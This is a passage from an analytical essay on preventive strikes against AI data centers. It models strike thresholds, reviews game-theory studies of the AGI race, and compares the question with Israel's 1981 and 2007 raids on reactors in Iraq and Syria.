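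Hardening also has to raise the direct cost of an attack. If that cost stayed at 2, hardened sites would raise the threshold only to 0.19. Karl Mueller of RAND makes the same point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that a government has little reason not to try an attack with almost no direct cost, even if it will probably fail. If a covert cyberattack has a direct cost of 0.1, works one time in ten and leaves no trace that would allow retaliation, the threshold is 0.01, so a government would use it against almost any rival project that worried it. A missile strike is very different. Barnett and Scher point out that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that sabotage has typically happened during wartime. If the direct cost of a missile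 strike were 20 instead of 2, the threshold for exposed sites would be 0.38.

For a country behind in AI, with *H* at 4 instead of 20, the threshold is only 0.05. Mueller writes that such a country might gladly accept an exchange in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen".

However, a high threshold for attacking can leave the government worse off. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is 40 percent. If the sites are hardened, the government holds back and faces an expected loss of 40. If they are exposed, it attacks, and its expected loss is 20, including retaliation and the chance that the attack fails. If the rival foresees the attack and abandons the project, the government loses nothing. The case for exposure depends on the rival backing down in this way, and so on its ability to tell in advance which projects would frighten others enough to attack.

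### Fast repairs and wider retaliation

An attack achieves less if the victim can quickly rebuild or switch to spare capacity. Suppose quick repair cuts both the attack's chance of stopping the project (*s*) and the attacker's loss from retaliation (*H*) to a quarter of their former values. For exposed sites, *s* falls to 0.2 and *H* to 5, but the threshold rises only from 0.15 to 0.225.

This is a surprisingly small gain. Repair makes the attack less useful, but it also makes retaliation in kind less painful, and these effects cancel out as they did with hardening. Only the direct cost still matters, and the attacker now gets a quarter as much for it. If that cost is close to zero, the threshold hardly changes, so repair does very little to discourage sabotage of this kind. It does much more when only the rival can rebuild quickly, in which case the threshold is 0.6.

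The result changes if the attacker also risks retaliation against targets other than compute. Suppose this adds an expected loss of 10, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 to strikes on ports or power stations. Repairing data centers doesn't reduce that loss. The threshold for exposed sites is then 0.275 without quick repair and 0.725 with it. Quick repair raises the threshold because the attacker still risks a wider war but gains only a short delay.

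Resilience and the threat of wider retaliation therefore work much better together than either does alone. Mueller expects that punishment would probably have to go beyond a tit-for-tat attack on the other side's AI sector, although a response in kind is more appealing. Such a threat is hard to make believable. Nuclear and conventional forces may well discourage a large attack on American or Chinese infrastructure, but some limited or ambiguous attacks must fall below the level that would bring a nuclear response, and neither side can be sure where that level lies. Placing potential targets near civilian populations would make escalation more likely and the threat more credible. The remote sites that MAIM's supporters favor would do the reverse and lower the threshold for an attack.

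*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related comparison with nuclear war. In a nuclear standoff, the prize needed to justify a first strike is larger when retaliation would do more damage and when the attacker is less likely to disarm its enemy. The paper assumes that the first country to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, would dominate every other country completely. Nobody could then retaliate, and the point at which a country deploys its system does not depend on how bad a disaster might be. That result is about deployment, however. A country whose data center is attacked has not yet lost the ability to retaliate, so the fear of a wider war can still raise the threshold for a strike.

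### Waiting for a warning

So far the alternative to attacking now has been never to attack. A government could instead wait and attack later if it receives reliable notice that a breakthrough is close. Write *K* for the full cost of an attack, *c* + *qH*, which is 12 for exposed sites, and *w* for the chance that notice arrives in time. If a breakthrough is coming, a government that waits will either be warned and attack then, or get no warning and suffer the whole loss. Striking now beats waiting only if

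p > K/(sL − w(sL − K))

| Chance of reliable notice | Threshold for striking now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Good warning discourages a strike on exposed sites more than hardening does without warning, because a government that expects to learn of the danger in time has little reason to strike on suspicion alone. Hardening still helps. With hardened sites on both sides, a 90 percent chance of warning would raise the threshold for striking to 0.89.

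The calculation assumes that an attack's direct cost and chance of success will stay the same over time. Suppose the government instead expects the rival to move its machines into a bunker first, so that a later attack would have a direct cost of 10 and work only 30 percent of the time. The same 90 percent chance of notice then raises the threshold from 0.15 to just 0.17, because the government could do little with the warning. This supports the earlier case for an agreement not to bury data centers, provided that the two sides can also see enough of each other's work.

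A government that waits may still attack. If the chance of a breakthrough is 20 percent and the chance of getting notice of it is 90 percent, the government will attack 18 percent of the time, always because of a real breakthrough.

False alarms would make this worse. Suppose the warning system also goes off half the time when no breakthrough is coming, and the government attacks whenever it does. The threshold for striking immediately falls from 0.64 to 0.47, because a government that waits may still launch a pointless attack later. At a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough, the government still waits, but it ends up attacking 58 percent of the time, and in more than two-thirds of those cases no breakthrough was coming. If the alarm sounds 90 percent of the time whether or not a breakthrough is coming, it provides no information and the threshold returns to 0.15.

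The government could reasonably act on these alarms. In the example with a 50 percent false alarm rate, an alarm raises the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 20 percent to 31 percent, well above the 15 percent at which attacking an exposed site is worthwhile. If the sites were hardened, the threshold would be 46 percent, and the government would do better to ignore the alarm or look for more evidence. Exposure therefore makes mistaken attacks more likely even with the same warning system.

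### Whether an attack disarms the victim

All of this concerns prevention, but Schelling's loop also requires that striking first reduce the harm a country will suffer, which is doubtful for data centers. Bombing them leaves the victim's missiles, submarines and aircraft intact, so it does not protect the attacker from retaliation and probably makes it more likely.

Fear of attack can still matter. Let *a* be the chance that the rival will attack the government's data centers even if the government holds back. The government then expects to lose *aH* in any case, and only the additional risk should discourage it from striking. The threshold becomes

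p* = (c + (q − a)H)/(sL)

If *a* is 0.2, the threshold for exposed sites falls from 0.15 to 0.10, and if *a* is 0.5, it falls to 0.025. The fear of losing its own sites does not restrain a government that expects to lose them anyway. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's suspicion makes the other more willing to attack. Two governments that each saw a 10 percent chance of a dangerous breakthrough would leave each other alone in calm times, but they might both attack in a crisis if each put the chance of being attacked above 20 percent.

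This loop is weaker than Schelling's. However much the two governments fear being attacked, attacking makes sense only if they also have some fear of the rival's AI project, because an attack doesn't make their own data centers safer. But if the rival's military depends on the exposed compute, an attack might reduce the chance of losing one's own data centers from 0.5 to 0.3. The numerator then becomes 2 − 4, which is negative, so attacking looks worthwhile even if the rival's AI research is completely harmless.

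How close countries are to that point depends on which systems need the data centers. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the same volume, writes that countries already isolate their nuclear weapon systems from outside networks to a significant degree and could do so much more rigorously. He also expects that disabling an enemy's command systems would work only temporarily, so an attacker who wanted to remove the nuclear threat for good would have to follow up with physical strikes on the weapons or overthrow the government. An attack on compute meant to disarm a nuclear power would therefore have to begin a much larger war. An attack meant only to stop a training run could end there if the victim believed that was its purpose.

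Rivals could make agreed exposure safer by keeping military command systems out of the data centers it covers, but this would be difficult to check. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and inspectors would need access to secrets that neither side wants to reveal. They suggest that leading countries and companies agree to run military AI on distinct hardware or under distinct safety rules, so that outsiders can tell it apart. This would help with exposure too, but it would also show an enemy which computers to hit.

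### Games of racing and sabotage

The strike threshold is calculated with the rival's behavior held fixed. Two RAND studies use game theory to model how both countries will behave when each responds to the other.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The winner gets a payoff *A* and the loser a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, below one-half. If either hurries, both suffer a shared harm *R*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

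Hurrying while the other country goes slowly raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *R*, the expected loss from disaster that both countries share if either hurries. If the gain is larger than *R*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country hurries whatever the other does, although both would be better off going slowly. If *R* is larger, there are two stable outcomes, with both countries going slowly or both hurrying. For example, if first place is worth 100 (*A*), second place is worth 20 (*B*), and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a reckless one (*x*), the gain from hurrying is 20. Fear of disaster can then support restraint only if *R* is more than 20. Even then, a country that expects the other to hurry will hurry too, because it will bear the shared loss either way and can at least improve its chance of winning.

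Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round and earn ordinary profits from AI until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady progress pays well. It becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because there are fewer profits left to protect and the prize for winning matters more. A country can threaten to hurry in every later round if the other hurries once, but it has to be able to see what the other is doing.

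This game has no option to attack, and the risk of war is just part of the shared cost. It also assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about them. It is still relevant to the strike threshold, because countries that hurry give each other reason to think a dangerous breakthrough is more likely. A prisoner's dilemma over speed can therefore push *p* past the threshold on both sides, even if neither government was considering an attack when the race began.

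Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models sabotage directly. In the first version of the game, the economies of the United States and China would both grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Root does find conditions under which the two countries might cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading, but only after adding risks that accumulate and threaten both, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls.

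Repetition often helps rivals cooperate. As Abraham and colleagues explain, it helps if the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future. If the players know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Root's result gives some support to MAIM's forecast that rivals will interfere with each other's projects, but it counts against the recommendation to leave data centers exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to be enough, but the countries in Root's first game carry it out, and both end up poorer. Exposed data centers would make sabotage easier, which seems unlikely to help two countries that already have too much reason to attempt it.

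### How much a government has to lose

The calculations above set the loss from a rival's success, *L*, at 100, many times the value of the compute at risk. If the true loss is smaller, the probability of a breakthrough must be much higher to justify an attack. With *L* at 30 and exposed sites on both sides, the threshold is 0.5. With *L* at 15 or below, no probability would be high enough.

Fearon gives the best reasons for a smaller number. AGI would end the protection that nuclear weapons provide only if it let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in one blow or stop nearly every weapon the enemy launched, and he thinks neither is likely. To disarm an enemy, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand,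 and the defender could add decoys. A perfect missile defense would face similar problems, and a desperate country could smuggle nuclear weapons into its enemy's territory or hide them offshore.

Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is about 2 percent of China's and 7 percent of America's. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, but it has not been able to invade North Korea safely or force it to give up its weapons. Even explosive economic growth would not let a country with AGI conquer a nuclear power. He concludes that fear of losing the race does not justify costly or dangerous policies, including preemptive attacks.

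CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically give the United States or China geopolitical dominance, because whichever country built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and this might sometimes be unworkable.

Fearon's argument affects the expected harm from attacking as well as the benefit. If nuclear arsenals survive the arrival of AGI, they also survive an attack on data centers, so the attacker has to fear nuclear retaliation. With *L* at 30 and an expected harm of 10 from retaliation beyond compute, the threshold for exposed sites is 0.92. A government that accepted these numbers would almost never attack, so the exposure of data centers would hardly matter.

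One reason not to rely on this is that Fearon mainly addresses the danger that a rival country will use AGI for conquest or coercion. Supporters of MAIM also fear that the rival will lose control of its system, a danger on which Fearon says he has no considered view. Nuclear retaliation can't deter a system that no government controls, so for a government that takes this danger seriously, *L* could remain very large even if every nuclear submarine is safe.

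The other reason is that leaders act on what they believe. In his own chapter, Mueller argues that the speed of progress toward AGI and its real consequences matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect. In the formula, *p* and *L* are therefore estimates made by a few frightened people. A leader who believes the loss would be 100 will attack once *p* reaches 15 percent, even if the true loss would be 30 and the right threshold 50 percent. Fearon may be right about AGI, but his argument will not help in a crisis if the leaders involved do not believe it.

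Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is insecure. He acknowledges that the US government has a relatively small voice in this, since AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment. Clark describes a similar dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI may become helps leaders prepare but could also make a preventive attack look more attractive. According to the RAND study he quotes, the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think that change will be fast and that the first country to get AGI will stay ahead.

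It is not clear what Chinese leaders believe. Mazarr writes that most reports show Chinese experts expecting a gradual contest, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best models. Mueller adds that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, or might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Delaney thinks China probably would fear an American monopoly on superintelligence. If Mazarr is right, Beijing's estimates of *p* and *L* are both low for now, and a strike on American data centers would not be worth considering. If Delaney is right, Beijing's estimate of *L* is already high enough that whether a strike looks worthwhile depends heavily on warning and retaliation.

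The country that is ahead may be the one most tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash judge that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A country that already had AGI might expect its attacks to work better and its defenses to limit the damage from retaliation, both of which would make it more willing to strike. MAIM's supporters want data centers left open to attack so that a follower can stop a leader. But if the follower doesn't act in time, the leader can attack its rivals' equally exposed data centers to keep them from catching up.

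## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that French and Italian engineers were building for Iraq just outside Baghdad. On September 6, 2007, they destroyed another that North Korea was helping Syria build in the desert near the Euphrates. Both attacks were preventive in the strict sense, since neither country had a nuclear weapon or was about to attack Israel. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found no other peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941.

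An unfinished reactor, like a data center partway through a training run, is large, expensive and impossible to move, and its owner's enemies fear what it will produce. But neither Iraq nor Syria had agreed to leave its reactor open to attack, and Israel had promised nothing in return. The two raids are therefore better evidence about the temptation to strike than about mutual restraint.

### One building outside Baghdad

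Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, with a smaller one beside it (Reiter 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). The pair became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly that buying them was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

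Israel knew where Iraq's reactor was and had good reason to suspect its purpose, but it could not know whether Iraq would manage to make plutonium there unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear plants are not used to make weapons, had the right to inspect it.

Israel tried less drastic methods first. In April 1979, explosions at a plant near Toulouse damaged the reactor cores before France could ship them. Reiter attributes the explosions to Israeli agents, who may also have murdered three engineers working for the Iraqi program. The sabotage delayed Iraq by six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iran bombed the site in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did only minor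 damage. Supporters of MAIM describe roughly this escalation ladder, and in Iraq's case the early steps gained very little time.

Eight Israeli F-16s carried out the raid in less than two minutes, and every pilot returned. Fuhrmann counts ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian killed. The toll might have been much higher on another day, since most of the 150 or so other foreign technicians had that Sunday off, according to Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981).

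Iraq did little in response. It was already fighting Iran, and it showed little interest when Libya proposed a retaliatory raid on Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. Ten years later, during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, but none came close. The diplomatic consequences for Israel were greater. The British government told Parliament that the raid was clearly contrary to the United Nations Charter (Hansard, 1981), and the French president denounced it. In the earlier model's terms, the direct cost and the expected loss from retaliation were both low, which would make an attack attractive even to a government that thought an Iraqi bomb fairly unlikely.

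### The fuelling deadline

Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Once a reactor starts running, far more dangerous substances build up in the fuel, and bombing the reactor could scatter them over a wide area. Planners call a running reactor "hot", and they want to attack before it starts up.

Israel's government explained the timing of its strike on the Iraqi reactor in a statement that the United Nations (1981) circulated. The government said it had learned that the reactor might start up at the beginning of July or September 1981. Once the reactor was running, it argued, an attack would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people, so no Israeli government could have considered one.

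The plan was also becoming harder to keep secret. According to Time's *Attack*, published that year, Israel repeatedly postponed the strike before the plan leaked to an opposition politician on May 22. At about the same time, new intelligence reports indicated that Iraq could start the reactor in the first week of July. On June 5, Prime Minister Menachem Begin ordered the attack for June 7.

Begin had only weeks to act before the reactor started up, though by most outside estimates Iraq was still years away from having enough plutonium for a bomb. Israel faced this deadline because an attack would do more harm once the reactor was running, so it had to decide before it could learn much about what Iraq would do with the reactor. Inspectors might later have caught Iraq diverting plutonium, which would have been excellent evidence of its intentions, but by then Israel would have ruled out an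 air strike.

Fuelling a reactor is therefore like moving machines into a bunker, which in the earlier model removed most of the value of waiting for a warning. If fuelling rules out any later attack, a warning that arrives afterward has no value.

This deadline only restrains a government that cares about causing fallout. Iraq evidently did not care much in 1991, when it aimed missiles at the reactor at Dimona. Begin also had a motive to make the argument, because he needed to justify the raid, and nobody can know whether Israel would have left a running reactor alone.

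### Whether the raid bought time

For many years the raid had a reputation as a model success. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years.

Reiter disputes this, starting with the reactor. Its design made it a poor source of plutonium, though experts' estimates of how much it could produce varied widely. The highest estimate comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb that used so little.

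| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The CIA thought surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would find this hard to hide. Reiter's second argument is that inspectors and technicians would have caught any serious attempt. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries if it became suspicious. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports on declassified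 American documents suggesting that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the danger.

Defenders of the raid had less faith in inspections. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months in 1980, saying that Iran's bombs had left the building unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This is reassuring about 1980, but relying on the French as a safeguard would have required France to remain willing to offend Iraq, a good customer, for as long as the reactor ran.

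Tamsett's main argument is that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which turned out to be extremely difficult to produce. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that it probably would not have had one by then anyway, because its scientists had not solved weapon design problems that apply to both materials. For example, they still had to perfect the explosive lenses that compress the core and make the weapon small enough for a missile or plane.

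Both of them are guessing what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked. Iraq's actual response is clearer. Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been a prisoner since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. In a passage quoted by the New Statesman, the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer dates the new program to September 1981, three months after the raid, and describes it as secret and well funded, with its own staff.

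By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come from Jafar's memoir and from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who gave them in a 2003 television interview. Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called Hamza a professional liar. A former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza concluded that he had begun to exaggerate, though two former senior American officials defended him. Reiter does not say when the program reached that size. The journalist Bob Woodward put the staff at 5,000, in a passage reproduced in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*. Even that lower figure is more than twelve times the original 400, so it seems safe to say that the program grew enormously, but the $10 billion is much less certain.

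Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict than Reiter. She found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Reiter thinks Iraq already wanted a bomb before 1981 and was still some years from a working weapon in 1991. They agree that the raid increased Saddam's commitment and moved the work out of the inspectors' sight.

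The defenders are right in the narrow sense that the raid ended the plutonium route at Osirak, since France declined to rebuild the reactor even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. But Iraq spent the following years building a more dangerous program, which was stopped by a war over Saddam's invasion of Kuwait that nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981.

The bombs also missed the material in Iraq most directly useful for a weapon. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980, and Iraq still had it in 1990, when it planned to use it in a rushed attempt to build a bomb. Model weights stored away from a data center could similarly survive an attack on it.

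### A hidden reactor in the Syrian desert

Syria kept its reactor secret. Analysts at Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, reported in early 2004 that Syria had a nuclear program, but their director was skeptical, according to *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019). *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) recounts that Mossad got proof in March 2007, when its agents broke into the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief and took about three dozen photographs from a computer. The pictures showed North Korean workers inside a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon, a model that only the North Koreans had built in 35 years.

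The site, called al-Kibar, was a single building about 900 yards from the Euphrates and far from any big city. Syria had relied on secrecy to protect it, and once that failed the building was very exposed. In June an Israeli special operations unit got within a mile of it, took more photographs and brought back soil.

This exposure made Israel reluctant to talk to Syria. President George W. Bush proposed sending an envoy with an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor. The Israelis feared that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would stall until it was running. They also feared he might protect it by bringing in anti-aircraft weapons or, as the American official Elliott Abrams put it, opening a kindergarten next door. Al-Kibar would be an easy target only until Syria learned that it had been found, so talks could end Israel's chance of an easy strike. An agreement to leave data centers exposed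 could ease this problem, because neither side would give anything away by admitting that it knew where the other's data centers were.

American intelligence confirmed that the building was a reactor. But it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so it expressed only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. After the intelligence failure over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003, Bush would not attack on that basis, and he expected severe political damage from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert of Israel had the same photographs and concluded that he had to act. The two governments agreed on most of what could be seen at the site, but a Syrian bomb would have been a far greater danger to Israel, which in the model means a larger *L* and a lower threshold.

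In Syria, start-up again set the deadline for a strike, this time because bombing a running reactor might contaminate the Euphrates. According to an American intelligence video released in 2008 and quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), the reactor could have begun operating at any time, though weeks or months of further testing were likely. Barak, by now Israel's defense minister, told the cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river. He wanted to wait so that the army could prepare for a war in the north. Olmert argued against him at length, and suspected him of hoping to take over as prime minister and lead the operation himself. Even within one cabinet, ministers disagreed about when the deadline fell, and personal ambition may have affected their judgment.

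The cabinet voted to strike on September 5, and eight planes left that night. They jammed Syria's air defenses, dropped 17 tons of explosives, and all returned. The attack killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

### Room for denial

Israel said nothing after its 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor. In 1981 it had announced the raid on Osirak the next day, after a Jordanian radio station broke the news. In 2007 its intelligence officers had thought carefully about how Assad might react. In *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, Yadlin and Siman-Tov (2018) call the resulting idea of Assad's "room for denial" a conceptual innovation. Amos Yadlin headed Israeli military intelligence at the time of the 2007 raid.

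Assad had broken his obligations to the IAEA by building the reactor in secret, and he would be humiliated if people learned that he had built it and lost it. If Israel kept quiet, he could pretend that nothing important had happened and would have nothing to avenge. A public boast would have forced him to choose between retaliating and looking weak.

Israel therefore chose the smallest of its plans for an air attack, and afterward it asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment. American officials also stayed silent for months. Vice President Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who was negotiating with North Korea, opposed this and prevailed.

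Syria's news agency reported that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions in an empty area. Assad later said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Within months of the raid, he agreed to indirect peace talks with Israel through Turkey. Ten years after the raid, Syria still had not responded, according to Ynet.

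Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time, later told Ynet that his analysts had convinced him that an American attack would lead Assad to start an all-out war. He admitted that they had been wrong about Assad and that Mossad's director had been right. An error that large would matter a great deal in the strike model, because a government may hold back for no reason if it overestimates retaliation, or start a war if it underestimates it.

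The silence probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, and the two cases cannot show that it was necessary. Assad had stayed out of the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, which suggests that he wanted to avoid a direct fight anyway. Iraq did not retaliate promptly in 1981 either, even though its humiliation was very public.

It would also be hard to repeat with a data center under agreed exposure. Assad could deny losing a reactor because hardly anyone knew it existed. Rivals who had declared their data centers to each other could not rely on such secrecy, and any commercial customers who depended on one would notice when it stopped working.

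As far as anyone has shown, Syria never resumed the program. It bulldozed the site, and inspectors who visited for one day in June 2008 found particles of man-made uranium. The IAEA eventually concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Rebuilding would have exposed Assad's denials as lies while inspectors were investigating.

Whether a country rebuilds may also depend on how advanced its program is. In International Security's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country at an early stage may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and struggle to find suppliers. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and people with a stake in the program will press it to do so. Syria fits the first description well because it had depended on North Korea. Iraq also had foreign suppliers, but it had experienced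 scientists and a leader prepared to spend heavily, and it obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany during the 1980s.

Later events would have made a new Syrian program difficult in any case. The country fell into civil war, and in 2015 the Islamic State group took control of what was left of al-Kibar. According to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, nobody has known since then what became of any remaining nuclear material, including an alleged 50 tons of natural uranium. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018.

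### When governments attack nuclear programs

Israel's two raids may not be typical of attacks on nuclear facilities. To find a wider pattern, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Most of the attacks, including the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991, happened during wars already under way. In his own survey, which runs past 2000, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks.

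*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the study based on this dataset, finds that a government is more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or consider doing so, when the two countries have fought before, when the country seeking the bomb is highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverge. It finds no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters governments. The dataset does not include Al-Kibar, but the case fits these findings well because Syria was a dictatorship that had fought Israel in 1967 and 1973.

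None of the three conditions concerns how exposed the target is. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb and had poor relations with Israel. Fuhrmann explains this partly by the absence of a major war between them. An easy target does not seem to invite attack unless someone already badly fears its owner. Once that fear exists, exposure still affects the decision. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, so Israel needed to destroy only one site in each country.

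The finding about retaliation is the most worrying for supporters of agreed exposure, who rely on governments fearing for their own data centers. But it rests on a small number of attacks, so the failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Individual cases suggest otherwise. By Fuhrmann's account, the United States refrained from bombing nuclear sites in China and North Korea partly because of the likely military costs, and India gave up plans against Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. The dataset also includes only plans that later became known, and governments have good reason to hide the rest.

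Fuhrmann and Kreps also argued in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. But Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, as the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) recounts. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on patterns drawn from so few events, although one attack does not refute a claim about likelihood.

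A separate statistical study of armed conflict in general, by Sobek, Foster and Robison, found that a nuclear weapons program gives rivals time and reason to settle disputes by force before it is finished. Yet Braut-Hegghammer points out that governments had tended to bomb programs at an early stage, not when an enemy was about to have a weapon. Israel's two raids suggest that this is because the best time to hit a reactor is before it starts operating, which may be many years before it could yield a bomb and well before anyone can be sure that it will.

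### From open sites to hidden ones

Osirak was about as open as a nuclear site can be. Foreigners were building it, inspectors visited it, and its location was well known. This openness did not protect it, because Israel did not trust inspection to work and could destroy the reactor while losing very little. Iraq learned from the raid that letting outsiders watch a site does not make it safe.

After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Jafar persuaded Saddam that leaving would reveal their intentions, and that they should stay in and learn how to deceive the inspectors. The IAEA could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq continued its weapons work elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, mask the heat that might reveal them, and build walls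 that would blow out in an explosion but leave the frame standing, so that repairs would be quick.

According to the Duelfer Report, a later American investigation quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), losing the reactor and failing to replace it forced Iraq to pursue a more secretive enrichment program by the mid-1980s. Reiter adds that Iran and North Korea learned from the raid to scatter and hide their facilities.

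A government that attacks while its rival is exposed should therefore expect the next target to be much harder to find. In the strike model, *s* has to be the chance of stopping the whole project, so an attack that is almost certain to destroy the building may still have a low *s* if the owner starts again in secret. Supporters of the raids can fairly point to Syria, which hid its reactor from the beginning, lost it anyway and apparently never built another. Iraq is more troubling for anyone hoping to stop a rich and determined rival. In 1981 Israel knew exactly where the center of Iraq's nuclear program was. Ten years later, American bombers missed some of the program's facilities because the United States did not know where they were, or even that they existed.

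## Strikes considered and dropped: China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994

Judging how strongly an exposed nuclear site tempts an enemy to attack requires looking at the sites that a frightened government could have hit and didn't, as well as the sites that governments bombed. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria can't show this on their own. If governments had bombed two of twenty vulnerable reactors, a list of raids would look the same as if only those two existed.

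There are several possible cases of a preventive attack that was considered and then dropped. Prebeck, in a study from the US Air Force's Air University, points to American interest in a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and to the border clashes of 1969 that brought the Soviet Union and China close to one. Fuhrmann and Kreps's dataset corrects part of the bias by including near misses, but it can't capture sites that no government felt threatened enough to plan to bomb. Such records can't be used to calculate how often exposure leads to attack, but they can show what stopped a government that had both the means and a motive. The two best cases are the strikes the United States considered against China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994.

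### Looking for a way to stop China's bomb

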